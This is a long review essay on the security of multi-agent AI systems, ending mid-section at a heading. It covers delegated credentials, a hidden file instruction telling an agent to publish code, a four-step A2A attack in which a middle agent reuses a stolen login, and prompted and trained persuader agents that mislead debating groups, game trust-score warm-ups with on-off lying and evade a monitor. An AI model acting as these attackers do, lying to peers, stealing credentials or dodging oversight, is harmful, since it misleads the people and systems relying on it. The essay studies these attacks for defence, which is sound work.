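Ramil and colleagues propose a way to detect when someone has secretly replaced an agent's model. In their hypothetical example, a trading bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if the response time rose to 280 milliseconds, but not if it rose to 230. The alarm would probably not go off if a malicious message misled F, because F would still be running its usual model at its usual speed.

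A trading bot's owner has given it permission to trade up to $50,000 over 30 days. Trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes on the blockchain, which gives the owner time to revoke the permission. But a revocation takes about four minutes to become final, so the owner has about nine minutes to react. The bot could also avoid the wait by splitting a $50,000 trade into five trades of $10,000.

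### What a valid credential can't prevent

A booking can go wrong even when every credential in the chain is valid. C might misread a price in Norwegian kroner as euros. T might also ask F for the cheapest flight without mentioning that the traveller has to arrive by noon. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this loss of context the transitive delegation problem. F's actions would be properly authenticated but would no longer match what the traveller authorised.

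Harm can also come from combining permitted actions. Suppose F may read the traveller's calendar and may send messages to airlines. Each permission is reasonable, but F could use both to tell an airline that the traveller must be in Oslo on Friday, and the airline could raise the price. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. Bounded Agents can reject combinations of actions, but only those that someone has thought to forbid.

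The confused-deputy problem arises when a party with authority uses it for someone who lacks it. C has no permission to spend money, but it could tell F that the airline now requires a €20 fee, payable to a certain account. F is allowed to spend €20, so it will pay if it believes C. C has not exceeded its authority, and F's credential is genuine. Reid and colleagues describe this failure as one agent treating another's request as a properly approved instruction. In a variant, an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it.

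One defence is to make F check the requester's authority as well as its own. The intersection of F's €20 and C's €0 is €0, so F would refuse. This works for requests, but C's job is to supply facts, and F has to act on some of them. Zhou and Zhang therefore separate information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise one. C could persuade F that a fare exists without giving F permission to pay anyone. If C lies about the fare, F can still make a bad reservation within its own authority.

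An example from Ibrahim and Li shows both the value and the limit of credentials. A document-reading agent opens a file containing a hidden instruction to publish a company's code. The agent can't obey because it only has permission to read. But the planning agent that supervises it can delegate the right to change code to another agent. If the reader passes the instruction up and the planner accepts it, the planner can issue a valid credential for the harmful action.

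### Who answers for the loss?

Tomašev and colleagues want liability to follow the contracts. If the traveller lost €280 on a fare that never existed, the traveller would claim from T, T from F, and F from C. No agent could escape liability by blaming a subcontractor.

They worry that long chains will create an "accountability vacuum", because nobody can expect a traveller to audit an agent several links away. They also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without question. A language model has a similar zone, since it generally does whatever its training and instructions don't forbid. Each agent in a long chain may then become an "unthinking router" that passes on requests without examining them.

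Tomašev and colleagues would train agents to question requests that are technically safe but doubtful in context. For example, F might ask before reserving a cheap "Oslo" flight that lands at Torp, about 110 km from the city. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

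Tomašev and colleagues offer this as a proposal and report no experiments. Their description of the problem is convincing, but each option at a firebreak has a weakness.

An agent that accepts full liability becomes an insurer. If 2% of F's bookings fail at a cost of €280 each, F has to charge at least €5.60 per booking to cover the losses. A rival that skips the checks and disappears after a failure can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that competition could reward agents for avoiding expensive checks, so they call for compulsory checks on tasks such as financial transactions and for agents to put down a deposit before starting work. But if F is handling 100 bookings and one faulty price feed ruins them all, the loss is €28,000, and a deposit sized for one booking would cover 1% of it. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their own design can prove who is liable but can't force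 anyone to pay more than the money already set aside.

Going back to the human for approval works only if the human pays attention. A traveller who gets a dozen approval requests for one trip will probably start accepting them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, and warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control is there mainly to take the blame. They suggest interrupting people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. The stakes are easy enough to measure by comparing amounts such as €20 and €280. Uncertainty is harder to measure, because an agent that believes a false message may not ask. Tomašev and colleagues also note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

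The proposal would also cancel an agent's credentials along the whole chain if its reputation suddenly dropped. That would be dangerous with a reputation system as easy to manipulate as the ERC-8004 registries, because a competitor could use a single fake rating to shut down an honest F in the middle of a job.

Firebreaks look most useful for jobs like this booking, where the possible loss is known in advance and someone can check the result with the airline. In open-ended research, an error may surface only long after the agent has been paid and the deposit returned.

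### Identity in A2A and the standards under discussion

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different companies find each other and delegate tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0.0 lacks much of the chain described above.

Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file listing its name, skills, address and login requirements. The agent's operator writes the card, and signing it is optional. A signature confirms who published the card but not whether the agent has the skills it advertises.

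A2A also checks identity only between neighbours. F knows that T sent the request, but the protocol doesn't tell C that the job began with the traveller. Lotfi and colleagues describe how a dishonest agent in the middle could exploit this:

1. C needs a login for another service and asks for one.
2. The request travels back through F and T to the traveller, without any record of which agent made it.
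3. The traveller sees a request that seems to come from T, and approves it.
4. F keeps a copy of the login as it passes down the chain, and uses it again later.

Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the written specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, and then searched it for attacks. The automated process accepted 15 distinct candidates, and the researchers confirmed 11 by hand. All 11 work even if every agent follows the rules and turns on the optional protections. For three of them, including the stolen login and the false skills, the researchers also used machine-checked models to confirm that the attack was possible under the current rules and that a proposed fix would stop it.

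The fix for the stolen login is to use a signed token that carries the original user's identity and the whole delegation chain, along with logins that only the intended agent can use. To counter false skills, Lotfi and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party vouch for each skill. They reported the two findings they considered most severe, including the loss of identity along a chain, and are working with A2A's steering committee on changes. Operators needn't wait for those changes, since Liu and colleagues produced signed delegation records for A2A without modifying it. But such records help only if the other companies in the chain also check them.

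Official standards cover the general tools better than their use by agents. The World Wide Web Consortium published version 2.0 of its verifiable credentials format in May 2025. OAuth is the established way for people to give apps limited access to their accounts, but Ibrahim and Li argue that it wasn't designed for agents that delegate to other agents. South and colleagues have proposed an extension that adds credentials for agents.

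Delegation between agents is at an earlier stage. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes HDP, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. HDP uses a chain of signatures to trace an agent's action back to the human who authorised it. Another draft, the Agent Passport System of February 2026, gives each agent only one parent. According to Liu and colleagues, revoking a link would cancel everything below it, so C would lose its authority to work for H as well. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and neither of these is an adopted standard. NIST is also still asking industry for advice, in the draft by Booth and colleagues.

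## How one agent can move a group's opinion

An agent with valid credentials can still talk others into a bad decision. Every member of the panel that approves the Oslo booking is allowed to argue for its view, so a member that secretly works for a dishonest seller can keep arguing until the rest agree.

Suppose the panel has six members and P6 is dishonest. Each member's opinion is the probability it gives to the €280 fare being genuine. The five honest members have noticed something odd about the seller, so they start at 0.2. P6 reports 1 in every round.

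### Discussion as repeated averaging

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) treats a group's discussion as repeated averaging. It uses a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people influence one another. In an older model by Morris DeGroot, members repeatedly average their opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen added a permanent pull on each member towards their starting opinion.

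In each round, member *i* moves to

new *b*ᵢ = γ × *s*ᵢ + (1 − γ)α × *b*ᵢ + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ.

The first term is the starting belief *s*ᵢ, which the member formed before hearing anyone else. Its weight γ is the member's stubbornness. The second term is the current belief *b*ᵢ, and a high α makes the member slow to change it. The third term is the average of the peers' current beliefs, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention member *i* gives to member *j*.

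Take γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, which gives the three terms weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. If everyone hears everyone, and each honest member divides its attention equally among its five peers, the peers' average in the first round is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. Each honest member then moves to

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.36 = 0.26.

Many papers merge the second and third terms into one. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives this shorter form and states that opinions settle if every member can influence every other, at least indirectly, and each has some attachment to its starting view.

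Once opinions have settled, a member's current belief equals its next one, so the second term no longer matters. The final opinion depends on how the remaining weight divides between the member's starting view and its peers. The peers' part is the member's susceptibility:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)].

In the example, ψ is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. An honest member's final opinion therefore comes 40% from its own starting view and 60% from its peers.

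### Why an agent that never yields wins

If the honest members have no lasting attachment to their starting views (γ = 0), their beliefs converge to P6's. In each round, every honest member gives 50% of the weight to its own current belief and 50% to its peers' beliefs, including 10% to P6's. The gap between the honest members and P6 therefore shrinks by 10% a round. Their beliefs pass 0.5 in round 5 and reach 0.72 after ten rounds and 0.97 after thirty.

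P6's opinion gets no more weight than anyone else's. It prevails because P6 contributes the same value, 1, to every average, while the honest members gradually average away their starting views.

Everyone ends up agreeing with P6 in any connected group whose other members are all fully agreeable. Suppose instead that the opinions had settled with some members still disagreeing with P6, and consider a member whose opinion is furthest from P6's. That member's opinion is the average of the opinions of the peers it listens to. None of them is further from P6, so all of them must be exactly as far away. The same is true of their peers, and so on through the group, until we reach a member who listens to P6 directly. But that member's average includes P6's own view, so it can't be as far away as the others, which is a contradiction.

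A second member that never changed its opinion would prevent the takeover. If P1 stayed at 0.2 and got as much attention as P6, the other four would settle at 0.6, halfway between P1 and P6.

### When the others keep part of their own view

When ψ is 0.6, P6 determines only a share, *x*, of each honest member's final opinion. Suppose P6 receives 0.2 of the attention wherever members can choose whom to listen to.

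If P6 is the hub of a star, the others hear nobody else, so *x* is simply 0.6. In a fully connected group, an honest member hears P6 directly and also hears four peers that P6 has already influenced:

*x* = 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8*x*), which gives *x* = 0.23.

If P6 is at the edge of the star, it can reach the others only through an honest hub. P6's share of the hub's opinion is *h* = 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6*h*), which gives *h* = 0.17. The other members hear only the hub, so P6's share of their opinions is 0.6 × 0.17, or 0.10.

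Abedini and colleagues measure the attacker's share of the whole group's average opinion, which includes the attacker's own. The table shows both measures, where *w* is the attention P6 receives.

| P6's position | Share of an honest member's opinion | Share of the group's average | Honest members end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | ψ = 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Fully connected group | ψ*w* / (1 − ψ(1 − *w*)) = 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
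| Edge of a star | Hub: ψ*w* / (1 − ψ²(1 − *w*)) = 0.17; others: 0.10 | 0.26 | Hub: 0.33; others: 0.28 |

If members vote for the booking once they think the fare is more likely genuine than not, P6 wins every vote when it is at the hub, but only its own when it is in the fully connected group or at the edge. To supply more than half of the group's average opinion, it would need 44% of everyone's attention in the fully connected group, or 97% of the hub's attention if it were at the edge. At the hub, it needs only a ψ above 0.4, whatever its share of attention.

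Orchestrated teams are usually star networks with the orchestrator at the hub, so the orchestrator is the most harmful agent to have compromised and the best one to protect against a bad worker. If P6 is a worker, lowering the hub's susceptibility alone from 0.6 to 0.2 would reduce P6's share of the hub's final opinion from 0.17 to 0.04, and its share of each other worker's from 0.10 to 0.03.

### Why more agents may not help

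Adding honest agents reduces an attacker's influence only if the other agents then give the attacker less attention. The table shows the attacker's share of the average opinion in larger groups, with ψ still at 0.6.

| Agents | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected, equal attention to all | Fully connected, attacker keeps 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 21 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
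| 101 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

In a fully connected group of 101 that spreads its attention evenly, each honest member gives the attacker 1% of its attention. When the attacker is at a hub, every other member hears only the attacker, however many join. The attacker's share falls slightly as the group grows, because its own opinion is a smaller part of the average, but never below ψ.

The last column describes an attacker that holds everyone's attention however large the group becomes, perhaps by writing longer or more confident messages. Adding members then does much less to limit the attacker's influence.

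### Testing the model on language models

Abedini and colleagues ran discussions with six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. Groups of four, six or eight agents, including one attacker, answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, then discussed the question for ten rounds, giving a probability for each of five options in every round. The researchers gave the attacker a random wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own.

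In one question, the agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message. All five honest agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash, initially chose "SMS_v2". The attacker, at the edge of a star network, argued that this obvious name was a trap and that the real tool was "petFood". The agent at the hub switched after one round, and the other four honest agents switched after two. All five still chose the wrong tool in round ten.

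The researchers measured such failures on the questions that every honest agent got right at the end of a discussion with no attacker. They counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one when the attacker was present. The table gives the results for groups of six. The last two columns are averages of the published figures for honest agents with different instructions.

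| Attacker's position | All groups | Honest agents told to be very agreeable | Honest agents told to be moderately agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 65% | 80% | 51% |
| Fully connected group | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| Edge of a star | 24% | 31% | 17% |

The order matches the averaging model's prediction. The overall figures measure how many answers changed from right to wrong. They happen to be close to the 0.67, 0.36 and 0.26 worked out above, but those are shares of an average opinion, calculated with a ψ chosen for illustration.

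Larger groups generally resisted the attacker better, but size helped least when the attacker was at the hub. Without an attacker, 0 to 14% of answers changed from right to wrong.

The researchers also fitted the formula to the probabilities that the agents reported. R², which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.85 for Ministral, the smallest model, to 0.98 for Gemini. When they fitted the formula to only the first seven rounds of discussion and used it to predict the last three, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97.

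The fit is good, but the set-up may explain part of it. Very agreeable agents had instructions to shift 70 to 80% of their belief towards a peer that gave any reasoning, which is nearly an instruction to average. Opinions also tended to settle in fewer than ten rounds, and the last three rounds are easier to predict if little is changing.

### Where averaging falls short

Making the honest agents more agreeable protected some groups, although under the formula higher agreeableness (ψ) always helps the attacker. When GPT-5 mini agents formed a fully connected group and argued only weakly for their own answers, the attacker corrupted 28% of answers on the tool questions if the agents were moderately agreeable and 2% if they were very agreeable. The effect was smaller with GPT-OSS-120B. Very agreeable agents may have followed the majority, which was honest. Adopting the most common answer protects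 a group with one liar, whereas averaging lets every extreme opinion shift the result slightly.

The formula also has no term for a model's existing bias on a topic. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) simulated discussions of contested topics between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The agents drifted towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic, regardless of their assigned starting views. Adding a constant pull towards that opinion cut the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88%.

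Such a pull can shift a group's opinion as much as an attacker can. Suppose all six panel members are honest and start at 0.2, but the model they share is biased towards classifying advertised fares as genuine. If each final opinion is 30% starting view, 60% peers and 10% a pull towards 1, the panel settles at 0.4, slightly higher than P6 could push the honest members in the fully connected group.

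Models may also distort opinions when they put them into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each had their own way of distorting the opinions they passed on. In groups with no attachment to their starting views, lopsided distortions built up over the rounds into a confident wrong consensus. Groups that kept some attachment drifted much less.

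### Weighting peers by their record

An agent can give each peer more or less attention depending on that peer's record. Abedini and colleagues tested this with a system whose owner asked some questions with known answers and gave each agent a trust score based on its answers before discussion. Every message then carried its sender's score, and agents were instructed to follow the most trusted peers rather than the majority.

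They tried three versions:

- **Warm-up.** Each agent answers ten test questions, and its score is the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64, and the score never changes afterwards.
- **Occasional checks.** Everyone starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions.
- **Both.** The warm-up sets the first score, and occasional checks then adjust it.

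Occasional checks lower an attacker's score slowly. Under the published settings, the score of an attacker that is wrong every time takes seven checks, or about 35 questions, to fall from 0.5 to zero.

The researchers also tested a version of the on-off attack, in which the attacker knows when the warm-up is happening, answers its questions correctly, and then starts lying. The table shows how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the three positions and both sets of questions.

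| Model | Ordinary attacker, no trust scores | Ordinary attacker, occasional checks | Ordinary attacker, warm-up | Adapting attacker, warm-up | Adapting attacker, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

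Trust scores helped against an ordinary attacker in every case except MiniMax with occasional checks. But against an attacker that adapted, a fixed warm-up score was far worse than no score. An attacker with ten correct answers scores 1, while an honest agent with nine scores 0.81, so the instructions required honest agents to follow the attacker.

Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates eventually catch such an attacker. But with both methods, three of the five models did worse than they did without trust scores. Updates help little against an attacker that wants to change only one decision. If P6 has a score of 1 and a check catches its first lie, its score falls only to 0.92. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that targets only certain decisions would be harder to stop.

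### The cost of stubbornness

Making every agent more stubborn would limit a manipulator's influence, but also the influence of an agent who is right. In the fully connected panel, lowering everyone's ψ from 0.6 to 0.2 would cut P6's share of each honest agent's opinion from 0.23 to 0.05. The formula doesn't depend on who is right, so if P6 were honest and the only member to have checked with the airline, its share would fall by just as much, and the other five would keep their mistake.

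Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn agents have more trouble agreeing, and that a stubborn but less competent agent can lead the group toward a wrong answer even if it is not malicious. This happened in *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, where three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Even so, its reasoning persuaded another model, Qwen-VL, to change its verdict 324 times.

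Groups benefit from members that can change their minds. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic puzzles, overturning a wrong consensus contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Gemini 2.5 Flash overturned a wrong consensus in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Stubbornness protects a group that starts out right, but it would make these corrections even rarer.

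### Persuasive agents and newer models

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found that one persuasive agent could lower a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40% and raise agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help. The attacker could become more convincing by drafting several arguments and picking the best, or by looking up documents to cite, even poor ones.

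Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already reported losses of a similar size, 10 to almost 40%, in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, using models that are now old. Three agents debated for three rounds, and one of them defended a wrong answer. With GPT-3.5, the group's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last. With GPT-4o, it fell by at most 6 points and sometimes rose, and agreement with the attacker went down on all four sets of questions. Warning the honest agents that someone might try to mislead them helped some models but not others.

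So even in 2024, the better model was much harder to persuade. Later results are mixed. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) used groups of three agents and counted how often at least one honest agent was wrong after five rounds, on questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first. In the last column, GPT-OSS-120B, a model from another family, replaced one of the honest agents.

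| Honest agents and task | No attacker | One attacker | One attacker and an honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

GPT-4.1's performance hardly dropped in mathematics but did in science, so a model that resists persuasion on one kind of question may not on another. The outsider improved results in all three cases, but some of that improvement may come from its own answers, because the last column includes its errors instead of those of the agent it replaced.

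Models that reason at length before answering are harder to persuade, according to *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025). They also become much more persuasive when they share that reasoning, which would help an attacker running on such a model.

Most of these attackers only followed a prompt. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker using records of how the honest agents had responded in earlier discussions. In debates with three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, it cut accuracy from 69% to 25%, compared with 43% under the strongest earlier attack. A language model monitoring the debates flagged 13% of those with the trained attacker and 59% of those with the earlier attack.

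One persuasive agent can still mislead groups of 2026 models, but how easily depends on the model, the task and the attacker's position. Ju and colleagues used a small model, and Abedini and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may better resist a simple prompted attacker, but an attacker could use them too.

Ju and colleagues also used their attacker to train a defence. They collected honest agents' replies to the attacker, then trained the agents to prefer the answers they had given in the same discussion without it. This largely removed the effect of both the new attack and the strongest earlier one. This approach is better than training agents never to change their answers, because the discussion without the attacker still includes honest peers, and an agent that corrected its answer by learning from them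 would keep the correction.

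## When agents believe a liar or follow the group

An agent that trusts others too easily will believe a liar, but if it never changes its mind, it can't learn from the only colleague who knows better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of each failure on the company's Claude models.

### The lying scout

In the first test, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. Its only information came from four scouts, whose reports the researchers had scripted. Each scout described part of the world, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

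Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as they have contradicted those of two other scouts. Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on the coast road moves at 80 km/h, the liar reports 20, and traffic on the inland road moves at 70. The average for the coast road is 60, so the first policy takes the slower inland road. The second policy ignores the liar and takes the coast road.

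Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, stayed near 85% accuracy however often the scout lied. The mid-range Sonnet models fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent. Newer models generally came closer to the second policy, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

This liar was fairly easy to catch because it lied at a steady rate and had no accomplice. An on-off attacker would have told the truth until the listener relied on it, and then lied. A second liar could have backed up the first and made an honest scout look like the outlier.

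### The fact that only one agent knows

The second test was a "hidden profile", a task the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 to study how groups pool information. Every member gets the same set of facts, which favours the wrong option, and each also gets a piece of the evidence for the right option that nobody else has.

Suppose four agents must choose between two flights to Oslo. All four know that flight A is cheaper, quicker and refundable. Each also knows one drawback that the others don't: A lands 110 km from the city, it arrives after the traveller's meeting, the fare excludes luggage, and the airline has cancelled it twice this week. Each agent therefore knows three points for A and one against, but together they know three for and four against, so they should choose flight B if every point counts equally.

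Anthropic's groups of four agents discussed choices like this about hiring, investments and property, then voted, in 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time in Mythos 5 groups, but only 17 to 36% of the time in groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the choices weren't hard.

A coin toss would have been right half the time. Tied votes, which gave neither option a majority, may explain some of the shortfall, but mostly the groups seem to have voted for the option their shared facts favored. Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that people discuss shared information much more than information only one of them has. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025)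 also found that language models consistently failed such tasks, using a benchmark of 65 problems, five of them adapted from experiments on people.

Because the lone agent scored nearly perfectly, an easy remedy might be to send every fact to one agent and let it decide. This works if the facts aren't confidential and one agent can handle them all. But it also makes that agent a hub, the position where a compromised agent does the most damage.

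### Why "be more sceptical" fixes only one failure

Suppose the agents choosing a flight count only facts that a second agent can confirm. This rule would stop a lone liar, but it would also exclude all four points against flight A. If the agents instead accept whatever a colleague tells them, they choose the right flight but also believe every lie. The other agents may be unable to tell a lone liar from a lone honest witness, since each reports something that nobody else has seen.

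Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured this trade-off in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after the researchers told it that four peers all agreed on a different answer. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

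| Questions | Right answers given up for a wrong group's answer | Wrong answers corrected by a right group |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23% | 60% |
| GPQA | 55% | 70% |
| SimpleQA | 71% | 94% |

Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers a model had already kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

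Hussain and Nielbo then tried five instructions meant to make models conform less. Every instruction that clearly helped models keep right answers also made them reject more corrections. On MMLU, the strongest earlier method, Reflection, raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected by 15.3 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if right agents face unanimously wrong groups almost twice as often as wrong agents face unanimously right ones. That could be true of a panel under attack, but among competent, honest agents, wrong agents probably face right groups more often. Hussain and Nielbo also wrote their own instruction, which favoured neither side, and the trade-off was much the same.

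Asking the models to work through the question before answering worked better, but only where they could derive the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences on MMLU, the models kept 77.9% of right answers, up from 70.7%, and corrected 72.5% of wrong ones, up from 62.9%. The instruction made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, where the models seldom completed a derivation correctly, its effect was similar to that of the other instructions. A derivation gives the agent evidence that didn't come from the group. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a calculation by another program to work even better, though they haven't tested this. In the Oslo booking example, the agent could get such outside evidence by asking the airline.

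Appointing a devil's advocate is less useful than it sounds. One peer who gave the correct answer reduced conformity to an otherwise wrong group by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, but a peer who offered a different wrong answer made no reliable difference.

### Following the majority and learning from it

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may have learned something or may simply be following. It is easiest to tell which when there is nothing to learn. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which agents made a choice with no right answer and no reward for agreeing. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that all ten models tended to follow the majority, though less strongly in larger groups.

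*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five GPT-4o agents on questions with a right answer. Each agent first answered alone. When the agents disagreed, each reconsidered under three separate conditions: without seeing its peers' answers, after seeing only their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The first condition is a control that many studies lack.

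Agents changed 37% of their answers in a control where they couldn't see their peers' answers, so counting every change as peer influence would greatly overstate it. When an agent had kept its answer in the control, seeing its peers' answers made it adopt one of them 29% of the time. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A further 487 switches happened only when the agents also saw their peers' reasoning, and these introduced slightly more errors (166) than they corrected (146).

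On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 46% of the time after reading the reasoning, compared with 42% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time either way, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

In another test, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent was right 14% of the time with one correct peer, 61% with two, and 89% with three. A peer who is right alone, as in the hidden-profile task, therefore rarely persuades the others. An agent that learned mainly from the content of an answer would depend less on how many peers gave it.

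Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that groups mislead models more easily than they correct them. They compared unanimous groups of six peers with split groups. Unanimously wrong groups raised the share of right answers that became wrong from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimously right groups raised the share of wrong answers that became right only from 32.7% to 51.5%. In split groups, even giving one peer a label such as "team leader" made models change more right answers to wrong ones.

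That conclusion probably depends on the models and the comparison. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, groups that were right changed more answers than groups that were wrong, on all three sets of questions. Qu and colleagues tested only four small models, which behaved very differently from one another. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous groups over 95% of the time, whether the groups were right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18% of its right answers and accepted 5% of corrections.

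*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence from over 10,000 communities of agents. Discussion improved their accuracy on mathematics questions, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. Hussain and Nielbo would expect this in mathematics, because an agent can check another agent's answer for itself. On political statements, which agents can't check this way, discussion often moved the group's opinion to the political right.

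### Herding among thousands of agents

Agents can herd without discussion if they see what earlier agents chose. In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. For each of 13 models, they created 17 separate "worlds" with the same 48 new songs. Agents arrived one at a time, picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

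In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations, which gave a measure of each song's own appeal. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In the last eight, the list was also sorted by popularity. The researchers measured how far each world moved from the independent one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

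*D* = Σ *p* × log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is a song's share of the recommendations in that world, *q* is its share when agents chose alone, and the sum runs over all the songs.

The average divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was sorted. Divergence grows faster than the shift in choices, so nine times the divergence means very roughly three times the shift. For example, if two songs tie when agents choose alone, a final split of 60:40 gives a divergence of 0.02 and a split of 80:20 gives 0.19.

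Early luck strongly affected how popular a song became. With sorted lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its own appeal did in all 13 models. In the human experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, but the models showed no consistent correction.

More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. The comparison with people is loose because they listened to and downloaded music, while the agents only read lyrics. The evidence that popularity counts cause herding among agents is much stronger, because each model had its own independent world for comparison.

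Even careful agents can herd. Suppose each agent has a private clue about whether a fare is genuine, and each clue is right 70% of the time. The first agent follows its clue. If the second makes the same choice, the third should copy them even if its own clue disagrees, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth agent learns nothing new from the third's choice, so it copies too, as does everyone after it. The first two clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they differ, the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. The group therefore ends up wrong in 9/58 of cases, or about 16%, even with a thousand members. If the same thousand agents voted based only on their own clues, the majority would almost never be wrong.

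Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026) derive a similar limit for a simplified model of agents with narrow attention in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. However many agents join, the group has no more evidence than a fixed number of independent agents would. A common source can have the same effect. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge reviewed the case with access to the original material. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion, so that later agents can recognise repetition.

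### Identical agents, identical choices

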